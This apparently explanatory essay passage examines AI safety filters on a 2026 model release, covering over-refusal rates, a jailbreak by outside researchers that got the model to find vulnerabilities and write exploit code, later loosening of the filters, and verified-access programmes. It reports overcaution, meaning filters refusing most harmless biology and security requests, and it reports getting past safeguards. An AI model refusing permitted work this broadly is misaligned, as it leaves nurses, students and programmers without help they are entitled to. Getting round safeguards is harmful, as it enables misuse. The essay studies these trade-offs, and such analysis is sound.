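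Even at such low rates, filters would stop more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rarer still. If one request in 10,000 is a serious attempt to build a weapon, a filter that wrongly stops 0.38% of the rest would turn away 38 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and at 0.05% it would turn away five. Most of those refusals would go to the same people, such as nurses and chemistry students, because the filters look for particular subjects.

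Anthropic accepted many more refusals of harmless requests when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company feared serious misuse because the model was so capable in biology and computer security, so it set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" and that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

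Outside testers noticed the filters' effects at once. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the filters activated on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic accurately reported very low rates of over-refusal for the same model, but it had tested the model without the filters.

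Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that to get the controls lifted, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an interest in playing down the jailbreak. If that's right, programmers met more false refusals in exchange for very little added safety.

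So jailbreaks can cause false refusals as well as result from them. Professional researchers prompted the change in this case, and there is no sign that hobbyists were involved. But if some of the newly blocked programmers looked for workarounds, and Anthropic tightened the filter again in response, jailbreaks and false refusals would each cause more of the other.

How far this happened is unclear. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Someone who wants a blood test explained probably gets a good explanation that way and doesn't need a jailbreak. A user paying for the best model to help with a hard problem may be less satisfied. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different firms' models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly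 because of these interventions. He earns his living from people who use several models, so he is likely to hear that complaint and has some reason to repeat it. Still, the customers he describes were turning to other models.

Telling users that a filter has stepped in could also affect their behaviour. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that users couldn't see, covering work on building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make them visible, while warning that false positives might increase as it adjusted the filters. A person who doesn't know about a filter can't resent it or try to get round it, and may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Making the safeguards visible is fairer to users, but it could lead to more jailbreak attempts even if the number of refusals stays the same.

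Anthropic then loosened the filters. In August it rewrote the rules for the biology filter, retrained it, and reported that interventions on biology questions had fallen by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Axios reported that with Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Both reductions are from a very high starting point, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter is still more likely to intervene than the one on Opus 5.

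### Access for people who can prove who they are

A biologist studying a dangerous virus and a terrorist may need the same information, so even a better filter can't always help the biologist without also helping the terrorist. Developers have therefore begun checking who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of Claude with looser biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security work. The most permissive version of the September model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is open only to vetted people and organisations. When it came out, approved life scientists could apply to use it, but security professionals had to wait.

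Verified access should remove the need for workarounds among the people it admits. An approved security analyst has nothing to gain from disguising a request and might lose approval by doing so. It is unknown whether this has worked, because Anthropic describes the programmes but doesn't say how many people joined or whether members tried to get past the filters less often afterwards. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because people who apply are probably more patient and law-abiding than those who don't, and might have made few attempts anyway.

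The programmes also do little for most everyday jailbreakers. The tenant has no locksmith's credentials to verify, and no developer is likely to set up a verification scheme for novelists. A student learning about computer security at home may have no employer to vouch for her. Only better filters and better-judged replies would help these people.

### What developers measure instead

Nearly all of what developers publish about jailbreaking concerns how often attacks succeed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired testers from Trajectory Labs, who sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Results like these measure how well a safeguard holds up against people paid to attack it, but not whether fewer ordinary users wanted to get past it.

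Even if we had the missing figures, stronger safeguards would make them harder to interpret. If attempts fell after a developer both reduced false refusals and made jailbreaks less likely to work, the stronger safeguards could explain the whole fall, much as better security probably did more than new features to end iPhone jailbreaking. Attempts could also rise for a while because people who used to succeed the first time would have to try repeatedly.

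Anthropic's August update comes closest to a usable experiment. It loosened only the biology filter, on 7 August, and the company did not announce a similar change to the cybersecurity filter until September. Anthropic could count how many biology users reworded blocked questions or pasted in known jailbreak prompts in the weeks before and after the update, and compare them with people asking about cybersecurity over the same weeks. Some drop in these attempts would be automatic, because users don't need to reword a question that gets an answer. A better test would follow people whom the biology filter had often blocked before August and who also asked about other subjects. If they became less likely to try jailbreaks on subjects where the rules had not changed, that would be the first good evidence that false refusals make people less willing to respect other refusals.
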